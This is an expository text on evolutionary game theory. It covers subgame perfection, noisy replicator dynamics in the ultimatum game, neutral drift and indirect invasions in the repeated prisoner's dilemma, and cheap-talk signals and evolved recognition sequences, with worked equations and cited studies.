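A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would hurt the agent that carried it out. If a responder refuses every offer below 20 coins, the proposer's best response is to offer 20, and the responder never has to refuse. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But if the proposer did offer 10, the responder would give up 10 coins by refusing.

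Subgame perfection rules out such threats. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose policies are also best responses from every later point in the game, including points that play never reaches. When agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, we can find one by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. In the ultimatum game, the responder gains by accepting any positive offer, so the proposer offers one coin.

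Refusing low offers is also weakly dominated, meaning some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Accepting low offers earns the same when none arrive and more when they do. By contrast, a strictly dominated policy does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, so the incentive to abandon it never disappears.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposed a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its beliefs about the others, but these beliefs only have to be correct about situations that arise. For example, a proposer may offer half the money because it wrongly believes that the responder would refuse anything less. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a lower offer would earn more, but the proposer never makes one and so never learns that its belief is wrong. A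 Q-learner that never explores can make the same mistake if it underestimates the value of a low offer.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits Battigalli with independently introducing self-confirming equilibrium in 1987, and notes that less informative feedback allows more such equilibria. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1999), Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine narrowed the set by letting players use information about each other's payoffs. Independent reinforcement learners usually lack this information.

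### A game with two offers

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) reduced the ultimatum game to two possible offers. A high offer gives both agents 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both nothing if the responder refuses.

Let $x$ be the share of proposers who make low offers and $y$ the share of responders who would refuse them. A low offer earns $3(1-y)$ on average and a high offer earns 2, so low offers do better only when $y$ is below 1/3. A refuser earns $x$ less than an accepter, because the two differ only when a low offer arrives. The replicator equations are therefore

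$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-3y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x\,y(1-y).$$

The subgame-perfect equilibrium is at $x=1$, $y=0$. It is strict because play reaches every decision in this small game when proposers make low offers. The game also has a line of equilibria at $x=0$, with $y$ anywhere from 1/3 to 1. These all lead to high offers and differ only in how many responders would refuse a low one.

Dividing the second equation by the first and separating the variables gives

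$$\left(\frac1y-\frac{2}{1-y}\right)dy = -\frac{dx}{1-x},$$

and integrating both sides shows that $y(1-y)^2/(1-x)$ stays constant along every path.

Suppose half the proposers make low offers and 80 per cent of responders would refuse them, so the constant is 0.064. Low offers do badly and die out. At $x=0$, $y(1-y)^2$ must equal 0.064, which puts $y$ near 0.70, so most responders still hold the weakly dominated policy of refusing low offers at the end of an infinitely long run.

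If only 60 per cent of responders start as refusers, both low offers and refusers become rarer at first. When the share of refusers falls to 1/3, 23 per cent of proposers are still making low offers. Low offers then spread until every proposer makes them and every responder accepts. If half the proposers start with low offers, the dividing line is a refuser share of $y=2/3$. Paths that start below it end at the subgame-perfect outcome, and those that start above it end at high offers. If starting pairs are spread evenly over all possible values, exactly one third lead to high offers.

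No point on the line of high-offer equilibria is asymptotically stable, as we would expect from the strictness theorem. Still, a third of runs end on this line, because refusers drive out the low offers that would have put them at a disadvantage. The log-odds of refusing fall at the rate $x$, which shrinks exponentially once low offers are rare. In the run that starts at $y=0.8$, the log-odds fall by only 0.55 in total.

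Once low offers have disappeared, payoffs no longer affect the share of refusers. It can drift anywhere above 1/3 without changing what anyone does. But if it drifts to 0.2, a low offer earns 2.4 on average, more than the 2 from a high offer. Any small group of proposers who try low offers then grows, and the population moves to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Drift cannot undo this move, because a responder who refuses now gets 1 less in every game.

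Mailath points out that occasional disturbances push the population in this direction. If 70 per cent of responders are refusers and 10 per cent of proposers accidentally switch to low offers, those offers die out again, but the share of refusers falls to about 68 per cent. If the same accident recurs each time the population has settled, the ninth causes a lasting switch to low offers.

### Noise on both sides

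Gale and colleagues therefore asked whether high offers survive when agents keep making mistakes. If mistaken agents choose each action half the time, at rates $\delta_P$ for proposers and $\delta_R$ for responders, a simple version of their equations is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-3y)+\delta_P\left(\tfrac12-x\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x\,y(1-y)+\delta_R\left(\tfrac12-y\right).$$

Proposers' mistakes keep some low offers in circulation, which makes refusing costly. Responders' mistakes pull the share of refusers towards one half, which is enough to make low offers unprofitable. When noise is small and nearly all offers are high, the share of low offers settles near $\delta_P/(2(3y-1))$. Substituting this into the second equation gives the condition for a resting point:

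$$\frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(3y-1)(1-2y)}.$$

For $y$ between 1/3 and 1/2, the right-hand side is at least $3+2\sqrt2$, or about 5.8. High offers can therefore be stable only if responders are at least 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, the stable point has about 47 per cent refusers, and it remains when both noise levels are reduced in proportion. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is stable in either case, so the outcome still depends on the starting point.

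The payoffs matter as well. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, 60 per cent of responders would have to refuse low offers to deter them, and random mistakes would lead at most half of responders to refuse. Gale and colleagues show that no noise ratio can sustain high offers in that case.

They apply the same reasoning to the Best Shot game, in which two people contribute to a public good one after the other. In a two-choice version, the threat works only if at least 89 per cent of second movers would refuse to make up for a low contribution. This fits Prasnikar and Roth's experiments, in which people came close to the subgame-perfect outcome in Best Shot but not in the ultimatum game.

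### Dividing a pie of 40

For the larger ultimatum game, Gale and colleagues let proposers offer any whole number from 1 to 40. Each responder had a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. This game has 40 pure equilibria, one for each offer, and only the one with an offer of 1 is subgame perfect. If a share $\delta$ of a population learns from the wrong game and ends up choosing policy $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, the noisy replicator equation is

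$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (1-\delta)\,x_i(f_i-\bar f)+\delta(\theta_i-x_i).$$

In the main calculations, each policy started with a share of 1/40 and mistakes were spread evenly over all policies. The table shows the most common offer at the end.

| Responder noise | Proposer noise 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
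| 0.0001 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When responders are at least ten times as noisy as proposers, the offer is 9, or 22.5 per cent of the pie. It falls to 7 when both are equally noisy, and to 1 when responders are a hundred times less noisy than proposers. In the two-offer game, by contrast, equal noise leads to the subgame-perfect outcome.

A few refusers are enough to sustain the offer of 9. A proposer who cuts its offer to 8 gains one coin if the responder accepts and loses 31 if it refuses, so the cut loses coins on average if more than 1 responder in 32 would refuse. In the final populations, responders' minimum acceptable offers ranged from 1 to 9. Nearly all proposers offered 9, so refusals were extremely rare.

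It would also be easy to stop these calculations too early. With proposer noise of 0.01 and responder noise of 0.0001, the share of each offer soon stopped changing in its first five decimal places, and the most common offer was 9. Gale and colleagues continued until 15 decimal places were stable, and by then the most common offer was 1. At the earlier stopping point, the most common offer was 7 or 9 for every setting in the table.

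They warn against giving much weight to the number 9, because the final offer falls if mistaken responders favour lower thresholds. Adding more mistakes at the even split of 20 has almost no effect, because 20 is too high to become the final offer under these conditions.

### Why responders might make more mistakes

The argument for noisier responders rests on what each side has at stake. At the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a responder who refuses loses one coin, while a proposer whose offer is refused loses 39. Gale and colleagues assume that agents with limited attention make more mistakes when less depends on the choice. They set the noise level to

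$$\delta = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the agent's best and worst expected payoffs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Noise is highest, at $\beta$, when the choice makes no difference. For all 16 pairs of constants they tried, an evenly mixed start led to an offer of 9. Responders ended up roughly two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers.

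The final offer still depended on the starting point under this rule. For example, if every responder began with a minimum of 3, the final offer in the reported runs was 3. If the initial offers and minimums were all at least 10, it was 9 or 10. Gale and colleagues expect people to start in this higher range because everyday bargaining usually gives the responder more power than the ultimatum game does.

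Not every training method fits the assumption that responders explore more when their choices matter less. It fails if both agents explore at the same fixed rate. A method that randomizes more when its value estimates are close together fits it better. Differences in learning speed can have a similar effect. Mailath notes that play can converge to an outcome other than the subgame-perfect one if proposers learn fast enough relative to responders.

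### Do trembles remove weakly dominated policies?

Reinhard Selten's 1975 theory of trembles suggests an objection. If agents occasionally take unintended actions, every situation sometimes arises, so a responder who refuses low offers earns slightly less than one who accepts them. Given enough time, even this small disadvantage should eliminate refusers.

The reply is that mistakes also replenish the weakly dominated policy. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, showed that adding noise to the replicator equation does not necessarily eliminate such policies. Mailath works through one of their examples without noise, in which each agent has two actions:

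| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top weakly dominates bottom, but it does better only when agent 2 plays right. Right is strictly dominated, so it dies out. If both populations start evenly divided, the share of the first population playing top rises only to two thirds before right dies out, and the remaining third still plays bottom.

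When both populations have equal noise, with mistakes split evenly between the two actions, some agents in population 2 always play right, so bottom always earns slightly less than top. This disadvantage is proportional to the noise in population 2, but noise in population 1 keeps adding agents who play bottom. As the noise shrinks, both effects shrink together, and bottom's share settles at about 38 per cent instead of zero.

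The objection holds for some learning rules. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, studied a version of the replicator equation in which payoffs change the speed at which a policy's score grows. In the ultimatum game, the score for accepting low offers gains speed relative to the score for refusing them while such offers are still made, and it keeps that advantage after they disappear. Refusers therefore die out, although ordinary replicator learning may leave many of them. Laraki and Mertikopoulos proved that weakly dominated policies always disappear under this rule if learning starts at zero speed.

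The proof does not extend to policies that become weakly dominated only after other policies have died out. By then, such a policy may have gained enough speed to survive.

In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1996) extended the analysis to connected sets of equilibria that differ only in off-path choices. They gave a sufficient condition for drift to create stable states near such a set. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) found that off-path choices can also undermine the subgame-perfect outcome when they added defectors who would respond to an offer of cooperation.

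*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that a stand-alone two-offer game is an unsatisfactory substitute for the full game. It instead identifies a smaller game inside the full one for each equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. Equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilize, partly because proposers have more to lose by deviating. When a proposer offers 9 of 40 coins and keeps 31, about 3 per cent of responders refusing a lower offer are enough to deter a cut of one coin. When the proposer offers 20 and keeps only 20, deterring the same cut takes about 5 per cent.

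### Learners who experiment on purpose

Random mistakes are a poor way to test a threat, and learners who experiment deliberately can also leave false or unfavourable threats in place. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) finds this for patient, long-lived learners who update their beliefs rationally and try uncertain actions when the information is worth the payoff they give up.

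In one example, agent 1 can stay out or enter in either of two ways. If it enters, agent 2 chooses left or right without seeing which way agent 1 entered.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Enter by the first route | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Enter by the second route | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

Agent 1 always loses a payoff of 1 by taking the first route, so staying out strictly dominates it. But both routes reveal what agent 2 does, and agent 1 loses less by testing with the first if agent 2 seems likely to play right. When agent 2 mostly meets agents that enter by the first route, its best response is right. Agent 1 therefore learns to stay out, even though both agents would gain if it took the second route and agent 2 played left. Clark and colleagues proved that this outcome can persist, although it would not be subgame perfect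 in the game without the first route.

In another example, three agents move in turn and each can drop out or pass. Backward induction predicts that all three pass. However, if the first agent usually drops out, the second moves so rarely that it has little reason to experiment, and it may never learn that the third would pass. If all three instead choose their policies in advance and see one another's full policies after each game, the second agent learns what the third would do without testing it. All three passing is then the only outcome that lasts.

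### Refusals that change later offers

Many reinforcement learners play the same partner repeatedly, so a refusal can affect later offers. In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, Napel (2002) simulated two agents playing the two-offer game. Each agent kept its action if the payoff met its current aspiration, and otherwise switched with some probability. Aspirations moved towards recent payoffs and occasionally changed at random.

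In the baseline simulation, proposers made high offers in about 62 per cent of rounds. Responders accepted low offers in another 37 per cent and refused offers in only 1.5 per cent. Napel proved that when random changes are rare and aspirations adjust slowly, agents almost always reach an agreement, and the distribution of the random changes determines whether it is equal, unequal or a mixture of both over time. Agents that were slower to switch after a disappointing payoff earned more on average.

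Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, gave Q-learning agents separate tables of estimates for proposing and responding. The agents eventually settled on either fair or payoff-maximizing policies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) attributes fair offers in such models partly to responders who value future reward. These responders give up some immediate payoff by refusing low offers, which forces proposers to offer more later. Refusing is no longer weakly dominated in this setting, because it can increase the responder's total reward.

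## Policies that spread without an advantage

In the ultimatum game, responders who would refuse low offers can become more or less common without having any advantage or disadvantage over other responders, as long as nobody makes low offers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperation can spread among tit-for-tat players in the same way, and this can end cooperation.

### Evolutionary and neutral stability

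Let $E(y,x)$ be the payoff to policy $y$ against policy $x$. Suppose a whole population plays $x$ and a few mutants start to play $y$. In a definition that John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in 1973, $x$ is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than every possible mutant, provided there are few enough of them. This requires every $y$ other than $x$ to satisfy one of two conditions:

$$E(x,x) > E(y,x), \qquad\text{or}\qquad E(x,x)=E(y,x)\ \text{ and }\ E(x,y)>E(y,y).$$

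When mutants are rare, almost all encounters are with residents, so the payoffs against $x$ matter most. If those payoffs are equal, the few encounters with mutants determine which policy does better. A policy is neutrally stable if it meets the same conditions with the last one relaxed to $E(x,y)\ge E(y,y)$, so a mutant can do as well as the residents but not better.

Under the replicator equation, learning stays near a neutrally stable policy after a small disturbance and returns to an evolutionarily stable one, as García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A policy that is its own unique best response is always evolutionarily stable, but in a single population, an evolutionarily stable policy need not be its own unique best response. For example, if two agents receive 1 when their actions differ and 0 when they match, choosing each action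 half the time is evolutionarily stable, although every policy earns 1/2 against it. A mutant that chooses the first action with probability $p \neq 1/2$ earns $2p(1-p)$ against its own kind, which is below 1/2, so a single policy trained in self-play returns to the even mixture.

### From tit-for-tat to defection

Tit-for-tat is neutrally stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9. A constant defector earns only 1.4 per round against it. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators all earn 3 per round with one another, so neither policy has a payoff advantage over the other.

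In a finite population, chance alone then changes their shares. A common model is the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its copy replaces an individual picked at random. Let $f_k$ and $g_k$ be the payoffs to mutants and residents when there are $k$ mutants among $N$ individuals. A single mutant's descendants take over with probability

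$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\prod_{k=1}^{j} g_k/f_k}.$$

If the payoffs are equal, every ratio is 1 and $\rho = 1/N$.

A constant defector earns 5 against an unconditional cooperator. If cooperators make up a share $c$ of the population and the rest play tit-for-tat, a rare defector averages $1.4(1-c)+5c$, which exceeds 3 once $c$ is above 4/9. Under neutral drift the expected share of cooperators stays constant, so in a population of 512 the descendants of a single cooperator reach 4/9 with a probability of $(1/512)/(4/9)$, or about 1 in 230. Mutation keeps introducing new cooperators, so the population has repeated chances to reach that share.

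Defectors who invade just above this threshold do not keep their gains. Tit-for-tat does better than unconditional cooperation against defectors, so the cooperators who made the invasion possible become rarer as it proceeds. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of cooperators and defectors per tit-for-tat player. The replicator equation then keeps the following quantity constant:

$$(D+2C-16)\,C^{1/9}.$$

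A small group of defectors starts with $D$ close to 0, and $C$ falls from then on. If $C$ starts below 8, the constant is negative, so $D$ never exceeds 16 and eventually returns to 0. If $C$ starts above 8, the constant is positive, and $D$ grows without limit as $C$ approaches 0. Defectors therefore take over permanently only if unconditional cooperators make up more than 8/9 of the population when the defectors arrive.

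For example, if 60 per cent of the population are unconditional cooperators, defectors grow to about a fifth of the population and then die out. This leaves only 26 per cent as unconditional cooperators, and drift starts again from there. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes the same pattern for a mixture of altruists who do and do not discriminate. The population always repels defectors who try to invade often, because it has not drifted very far between attempts. If attempts are rare, it may have drifted past the second threshold before the next one. A steady supply of defectors can thus protect cooperation by keeping tit-for-tat's retaliation in use.

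### Indirect invasions

In an indirect invasion, one or more neutral mutants spread by drift and give a later mutant an advantage it would not have had against the original population. A population of constant defectors can be invaded this way. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a path through suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same payoff of 1 as they do.

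A third policy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's previous move. Suspicious tit-for-tat responds to the first cooperation by cooperating in the second round, and both cooperate for the rest of the game. With the payoffs above, the third policy earns 2.7 against suspicious tit-for-tat and 0.81 against constant defectors. It can therefore begin to spread once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 10 per cent of the population. Under the replicator equation, the defectors then die out, and the population settles at about 89 per cent of the third policy and 11 per cent of suspicious tit-for-tat.

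A policy is robust against indirect invasions if no neutral mutant can drift in and create an advantage for a second mutant. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that no equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is robust in this sense when the continuation probability is large enough. The proof covers every deterministic policy, however long its memory. A more sophisticated policy is no safer, because it still has to specify what it would do after histories that never occur, and changing those instructions does not lower its payoff.

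The theorem does not establish how long a population stays at each equilibrium or how much it cooperates on average. Both depend on the population size and on which mutants appear, so researchers have used simulations to study them.

### Simulations with an unlimited set of policies

The simulations use finite automata, machines with a list of internal states. Each state specifies an action and the next state for each action the partner might take. Tit-for-tat needs two states, and constant defection needs one. A mutation can add or delete a state, change a state's action, or redirect a transition. Because the number of states is unlimited, automata can approximate any deterministic policy as closely as desired.

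In the 2018 study, every population began with constant defectors. In each generation, individuals met in random pairs, and copies of them were drawn in proportion to payoff to form the next generation. The reported runs had 512 or 1,024 individuals, payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a continuation probability of 0.75 and one mutation per 10,000 individuals. Average payoffs moved repeatedly between the levels for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and the changes were smoother in the larger population.

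García and van Veelen then checked whether indirect invasions caused these movements. They treated a population as being in the same place while the same one, two or three policies made up at least 90 per cent of it, so that short-lived mutants would not count as a change. To test whether an automaton was an equilibrium, they calculated the most that any opponent could earn against it. The value $V(i)$ of meeting the automaton in state $i$ satisfies

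$$V(i)=\max_{a}\bigl\{\pi(a,\lambda(i))+\delta\,V(\mu(i,a))\bigr\},$$

where $\lambda(i)$ is the automaton's action in that state, $\mu(i,a)$ its next state after the opponent plays $a$, $\pi$ the opponent's payoff for the round and $\delta$ the continuation probability. The automaton is an equilibrium if it earns as much against itself as the best opponent does.

Large populations spent almost all of their time at equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 per cent of moves between equilibria in populations of more than 500 individuals, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, disadvantaged mutants also took over by chance.

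Short runs can easily miss the cycle. Robert Axelrod's 1987 evolutionary simulations had 20 individuals and lasted at most 150 generations, but even so, cooperation sometimes collapsed. In David Fogel's 1993 runs, mostly of 200 generations, cooperation emerged from defection, but the runs ended too soon to show whether it would last. Kristian Lindgren had observed cycles in 1991 in runs of up to 90,000 generations.

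In van Veelen, García and colleagues' *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), populations of automata also oscillated endlessly, and defection was much more common than cooperation. Reciprocity alone therefore did not produce high levels of cooperation, even though many cooperative policies were equilibria. A small amount of assortment, where individuals meet their own kind more often than by chance, changed the result.

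With the payoffs used earlier, a small amount of assortment can be enough for tit-for-tat to invade a population of constant defectors. Suppose a rare mutant meets its own kind with probability $r$ and a resident otherwise. A tit-for-tat mutant then earns $3r+0.9(1-r)$, which exceeds the defectors' payoff of 1 once $r$ is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Tit-for-tat can then invade directly, without waiting for a neutral mutant to drift in. Assortment also makes it harder for defection to return, since defectors meet other defectors more often. With $r=0.2$, unconditional cooperators have to reach 58 per cent instead of 44 per cent before defectors gain. Self-play with a single shared policy is an extreme case of assortment, because a changed policy immediately plays against itself.

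### What mistakes change

The proof that every equilibrium has a path out assumes that agents carry out their policies perfectly. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak point out in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that such paths are no longer guaranteed if every action has some chance of going wrong. Mistakes bring agents into situations they would otherwise never reach, so policies that differ only in those situations no longer earn the same payoff.

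Constant defection benefits from mistakes. When a defector cooperates by accident, suspicious tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round and receives 0 instead of 1. It therefore does slightly worse than constant defection among defectors and can no longer spread as a neutral mutant.

With a continuation probability of 0.9, tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium once players can defect by accident, because forgiving an accidental defection earns more than retaliating.

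Other cooperative policies can become strict equilibria. Pavlov, for example, can do so only if the continuation probability is above a threshold that rises with the temptation to defect. With the payoffs in the 2018 simulations, the threshold was 0.5 and the continuation probability was 0.75, so sufficiently rare mistakes would have made Pavlov a strict equilibrium.

A strict equilibrium can still be hard to find or easy to lose. Hilbe and colleagues note that chance in a finite population can help a mutant invade even when it starts at a disadvantage. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) evolved automata that sometimes took the wrong action or misperceived their partner's. Higher error rates led to simpler automata, less reciprocal cooperation and less tolerance of defection.

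### What complexity costs change

Neutral drift also requires that neither policy takes more resources to run. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) subtracts a small penalty $k$ from the payoff for each state of an automaton. An unconditional cooperator has one state and tit-for-tat has two, so among tit-for-tat players the cooperator earns $3-k$ and tit-for-tat earns only $3-2k$. Tit-for-tat then stops being an equilibrium, however small the penalty is, because its punishment state lowers its payoff but is never used.

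A cooperative policy can remain neutrally stable only if it uses all its states, including its punishment states, when it plays against itself. Van Veelen and García proved that such a policy has to defect in the first round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one example is a policy that defects twice, cooperates until its partner defects, and then starts again. When the continuation probability is 0.9, two copies of it each earn 2.62 per round before costs. An exploiter that defects in a cooperative round gains 2 but loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so defecting lowers its total payoff.

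This policy still has a neutral mutant with the same number of states, which keeps cooperating after a defection instead of returning to the start. Two copies of the mutant behave just as two copies of the original do, but constant defectors can exploit the mutant. Constant defection is therefore the only evolutionarily stable policy in this setting. It even has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share of the population that any mutant must exceed before it can gain.

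| Assumptions | Constant defection | Tit-for-tat | Evolutionarily stable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes or complexity costs | neutrally stable | neutrally stable | none |
| Complexity costs only | evolutionarily stable | not an equilibrium | constant defection |
| Rare mistakes only | evolutionarily stable | not an equilibrium | constant defection, and some cooperative policies if the payoffs allow |

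The jump from no costs to tiny costs is misleading for real populations, because the effect of a tiny cost depends on population size. If $k$ is 0.01, suspicious tit-for-tat earns 0.98 among defectors, who earn 0.99. In a Moran process with 100 individuals, a single suspicious tit-for-tat player has a 0.6 per cent chance of taking over, not far below the neutral value of 1 per cent. With 1,000 individuals, the chance is about 1 in 2.5 million, against a neutral value of 1 in 1,000.

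Van Veelen and García's simulations follow this pattern. Average cooperation rose towards its no-cost level as they reduced the cost, and at a fixed cost, larger populations cooperated less. One reason is that paths into cooperation usually need extra states, while paths out often remove them. Predicting drift therefore requires knowing how large the disadvantage is relative to the noise in the learning process, not just whether it is zero.

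### Signals that cost nothing

Drift can also lead to a better equilibrium. In the stag hunt, more than three quarters of a population stuck on hare would need to switch to stag before stag did better than hare. Arthur Robson showed in 1990 that a free signal can remove this obstacle. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2021), Heller and Kuzmics describe his idea as a "secret handshake" by which a few experimenters recognize each other.

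Suppose mutants send a signal that residents neither use nor react to. They hunt stag with partners who send it and hare with everyone else. A mutant earns 3 against a resident, exactly what a resident earns, but two mutants earn 4 each. If mutants make up a share $m$ of the population, their average payoff is $3+m$, and the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=m^2(1-m).$$

The mutants' share grows from any positive start, but slowly at first because they rarely meet each other. A lone mutant in a finite population has no advantage until its first copy appears. In a Moran process with 20 individuals, its descendants still take over 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral mutant. A lone stag hunter without a signal earns 0, so it never reproduces in this model.

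The handshake requires a signal that no resident uses. Suppose instead that half of the residents send one of two messages and half send the other, and that they hunt hare with partners who sent the same message and stag with the rest. They average 3.5. A mutant that also hunts stag with partners who sent its own message earns 0 against those residents and 4 against the others, an average of 2. No small group can improve on the residents' policy, although everyone would earn 4 if all hunted stag.

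More messages reduce the loss. If residents use $M$ messages equally often in this way, only one pair in $M$ hunts hare, so the average payoff is $4-1/M$. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, similarly proved that in two-action games where both players always receive the same payoff, the worst payoff in any stable set approaches the best possible one as the number of messages grows. This result does not extend to three actions, since Schlag also constructed a three-action game with an evolutionarily stable policy that uses every message and remains inefficient however many messages there are.

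Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull studied two-action coordination games in which players first exchange messages that don't directly affect payoffs, in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games* (2000). They found that for any finite number of messages, there are only finitely many neutrally stable payoffs. As the number of messages grows, more of these payoffs appear, and they accumulate only around the efficient one. Such messages thus make efficient outcomes more likely without ruling out every inefficient one.

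### Residents who react, and defectors who copy

An unused signal can also fail to help a mutant if residents' responses to it lower the mutant's payoff. In one example, a game pays 2 if both agents choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. The residents all send the same signal and choose B, but a share $a$ of them would choose A if they received a different signal. A mutant that sends the different signal earns $2a$ against residents by choosing A and $1-a$ by choosing B. If $a$ is 1/3, both payoffs are 2/3, less than the residents' payoff of 1.

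This protection is an untested threat, like the refusal of low offers. Nobody sends the new message, so $a$ can drift without lowering the residents' payoffs. Once $a$ exceeds 1/2, mutants that send the message and choose A earn more than 1. Schlag's analysis uses evolutionarily stable sets, which are groups of equally successful policies that together resist all others. In games where both players receive the same payoff, a policy that leaves a message unused belongs to such a set only if it achieves the highest payoff.

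Whether the two sides learn separately also matters. According to Schlag, Akihiko Matsui found that best-response dynamics led to efficient outcomes in pure coordination games when members of one population always met members of another. In the two-message example above, the first population could then settle on one message and the second on the other, so every pair would send different messages and hunt stag. A single population cannot split its messages by role, so there will always be some pairs in which both partners send the same message.

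Signals do not always help in other games. Schlag gives a game with conflicting payoffs in which the efficient action is dominant and stable without messages, but no asymptotically stable set exists once agents can send messages. Heller and Kuzmics study agents who want to coordinate but privately prefer different actions. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if the agents could not use further talk to move together to a better one. In such an equilibrium, agents always coordinate, choose their shared favourite when they have one, and reveal which action they prefer but not how strongly. However, Heller and Kuzmics found that agents may fail to coordinate when some of them have payoffs like those in the stag hunt, where the better outcome is also riskier.

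In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a handshake sustains cooperation only until defectors copy it. Mutants that send a signal and cooperate only with others that send it earn 1 against ordinary defectors and 3 against each other, so they spread. A defector that sends the same signal earns 5 against these mutants and 1 against everyone else. It does better than the mutants in every mixture and eventually replaces them. Everyone then sends the signal, so it no longer identifies cooperators, and cooperation would need a new signal to spread again.

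Repeated play weakens this attack. If agents use their first few actions as a signal and still punish defection afterwards, a copycat that defects gains only once before its partner retaliates.

### Recognition sequences that evolved

In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) observed such signals appearing without design. They compared 164 policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, neural networks and automata. For every pair, they ran the Moran process 1,000 times from each of three starting mixtures, with populations of 2 to 14 individuals. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and no mutations occurred during a run.

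They also trained three new automata to take over a population from an even start. Training altered the automata at random and kept those with the highest average probability of success against 150 opponents. The first learned to open with two cooperations and a defection, then to cooperate if its partner had done the same. The second opened with one cooperation and two defections when it met a copy of itself, and cooperated from then on. The third had no such opening sequence.

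The table gives their ranks in populations of 14. Knight and colleagues measured resistance by starting with 13 copies of a policy and one invader, and invasion by starting with one copy of the policy and 13 others.

| Policy | Recognition sequence | Rank for resistance | Rank for invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy, designed by people | cooperate, defect | 1 | 23 |
| First trained automaton | cooperate, cooperate, defect | 2 | 46 |
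| Second trained automaton | cooperate, defect, defect | 3 | 30 |
| Third trained automaton | none | 13 | 16 |
| 16-state automaton trained for payoff | none | below 16 | 1 |
| Constant defection | none | 102 | 101 |

On average, a single invader displaced the first trained automaton in 0.3 per cent of runs, the second in 0.5 per cent and the third in 4 per cent. A neutral invader would succeed in 7 per cent. Residents give up very few points to recognize each other. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each of two copies of the first automaton loses 2 points out of 600 during the opening sequence. An invader that does not know the sequence faces defection for most or all of the match.

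The same sequence handicaps an invader, because nearly all of its first partners are strangers, and some of them respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. The best invaders therefore tended never to defect first. Constant defection ranked second on both measures in populations of two, because it only had to earn more than its only opponent. Its rank fell to around 100 in populations of 14, where it also had to compete with residents that cooperated with one another.

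A designed policy called Handshake cooperates unconditionally once its partner has opened correctly, so a policy that copies the opening can exploit it. In populations of 14, Handshake's worst opponent displaced it in almost half of the runs. Collective Strategy uses a similar opening but keeps checking its partner and punishes later defection, and its worst opponent displaced it in only 8 per cent.

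Knight and colleagues attribute the sequences to the training objective, since policies trained for payoff, including neural networks, did not appear to develop them. An agent trained for payoff against a fixed collection of opponents gains little from recognizing copies of itself. But the objective alone does not guarantee recognition. The third automaton had the same objective, but Knight and colleagues trained it in a smaller population, with fewer states and a 1 per cent chance that an action would go wrong. With only three trained automata, these influences are hard to separate.

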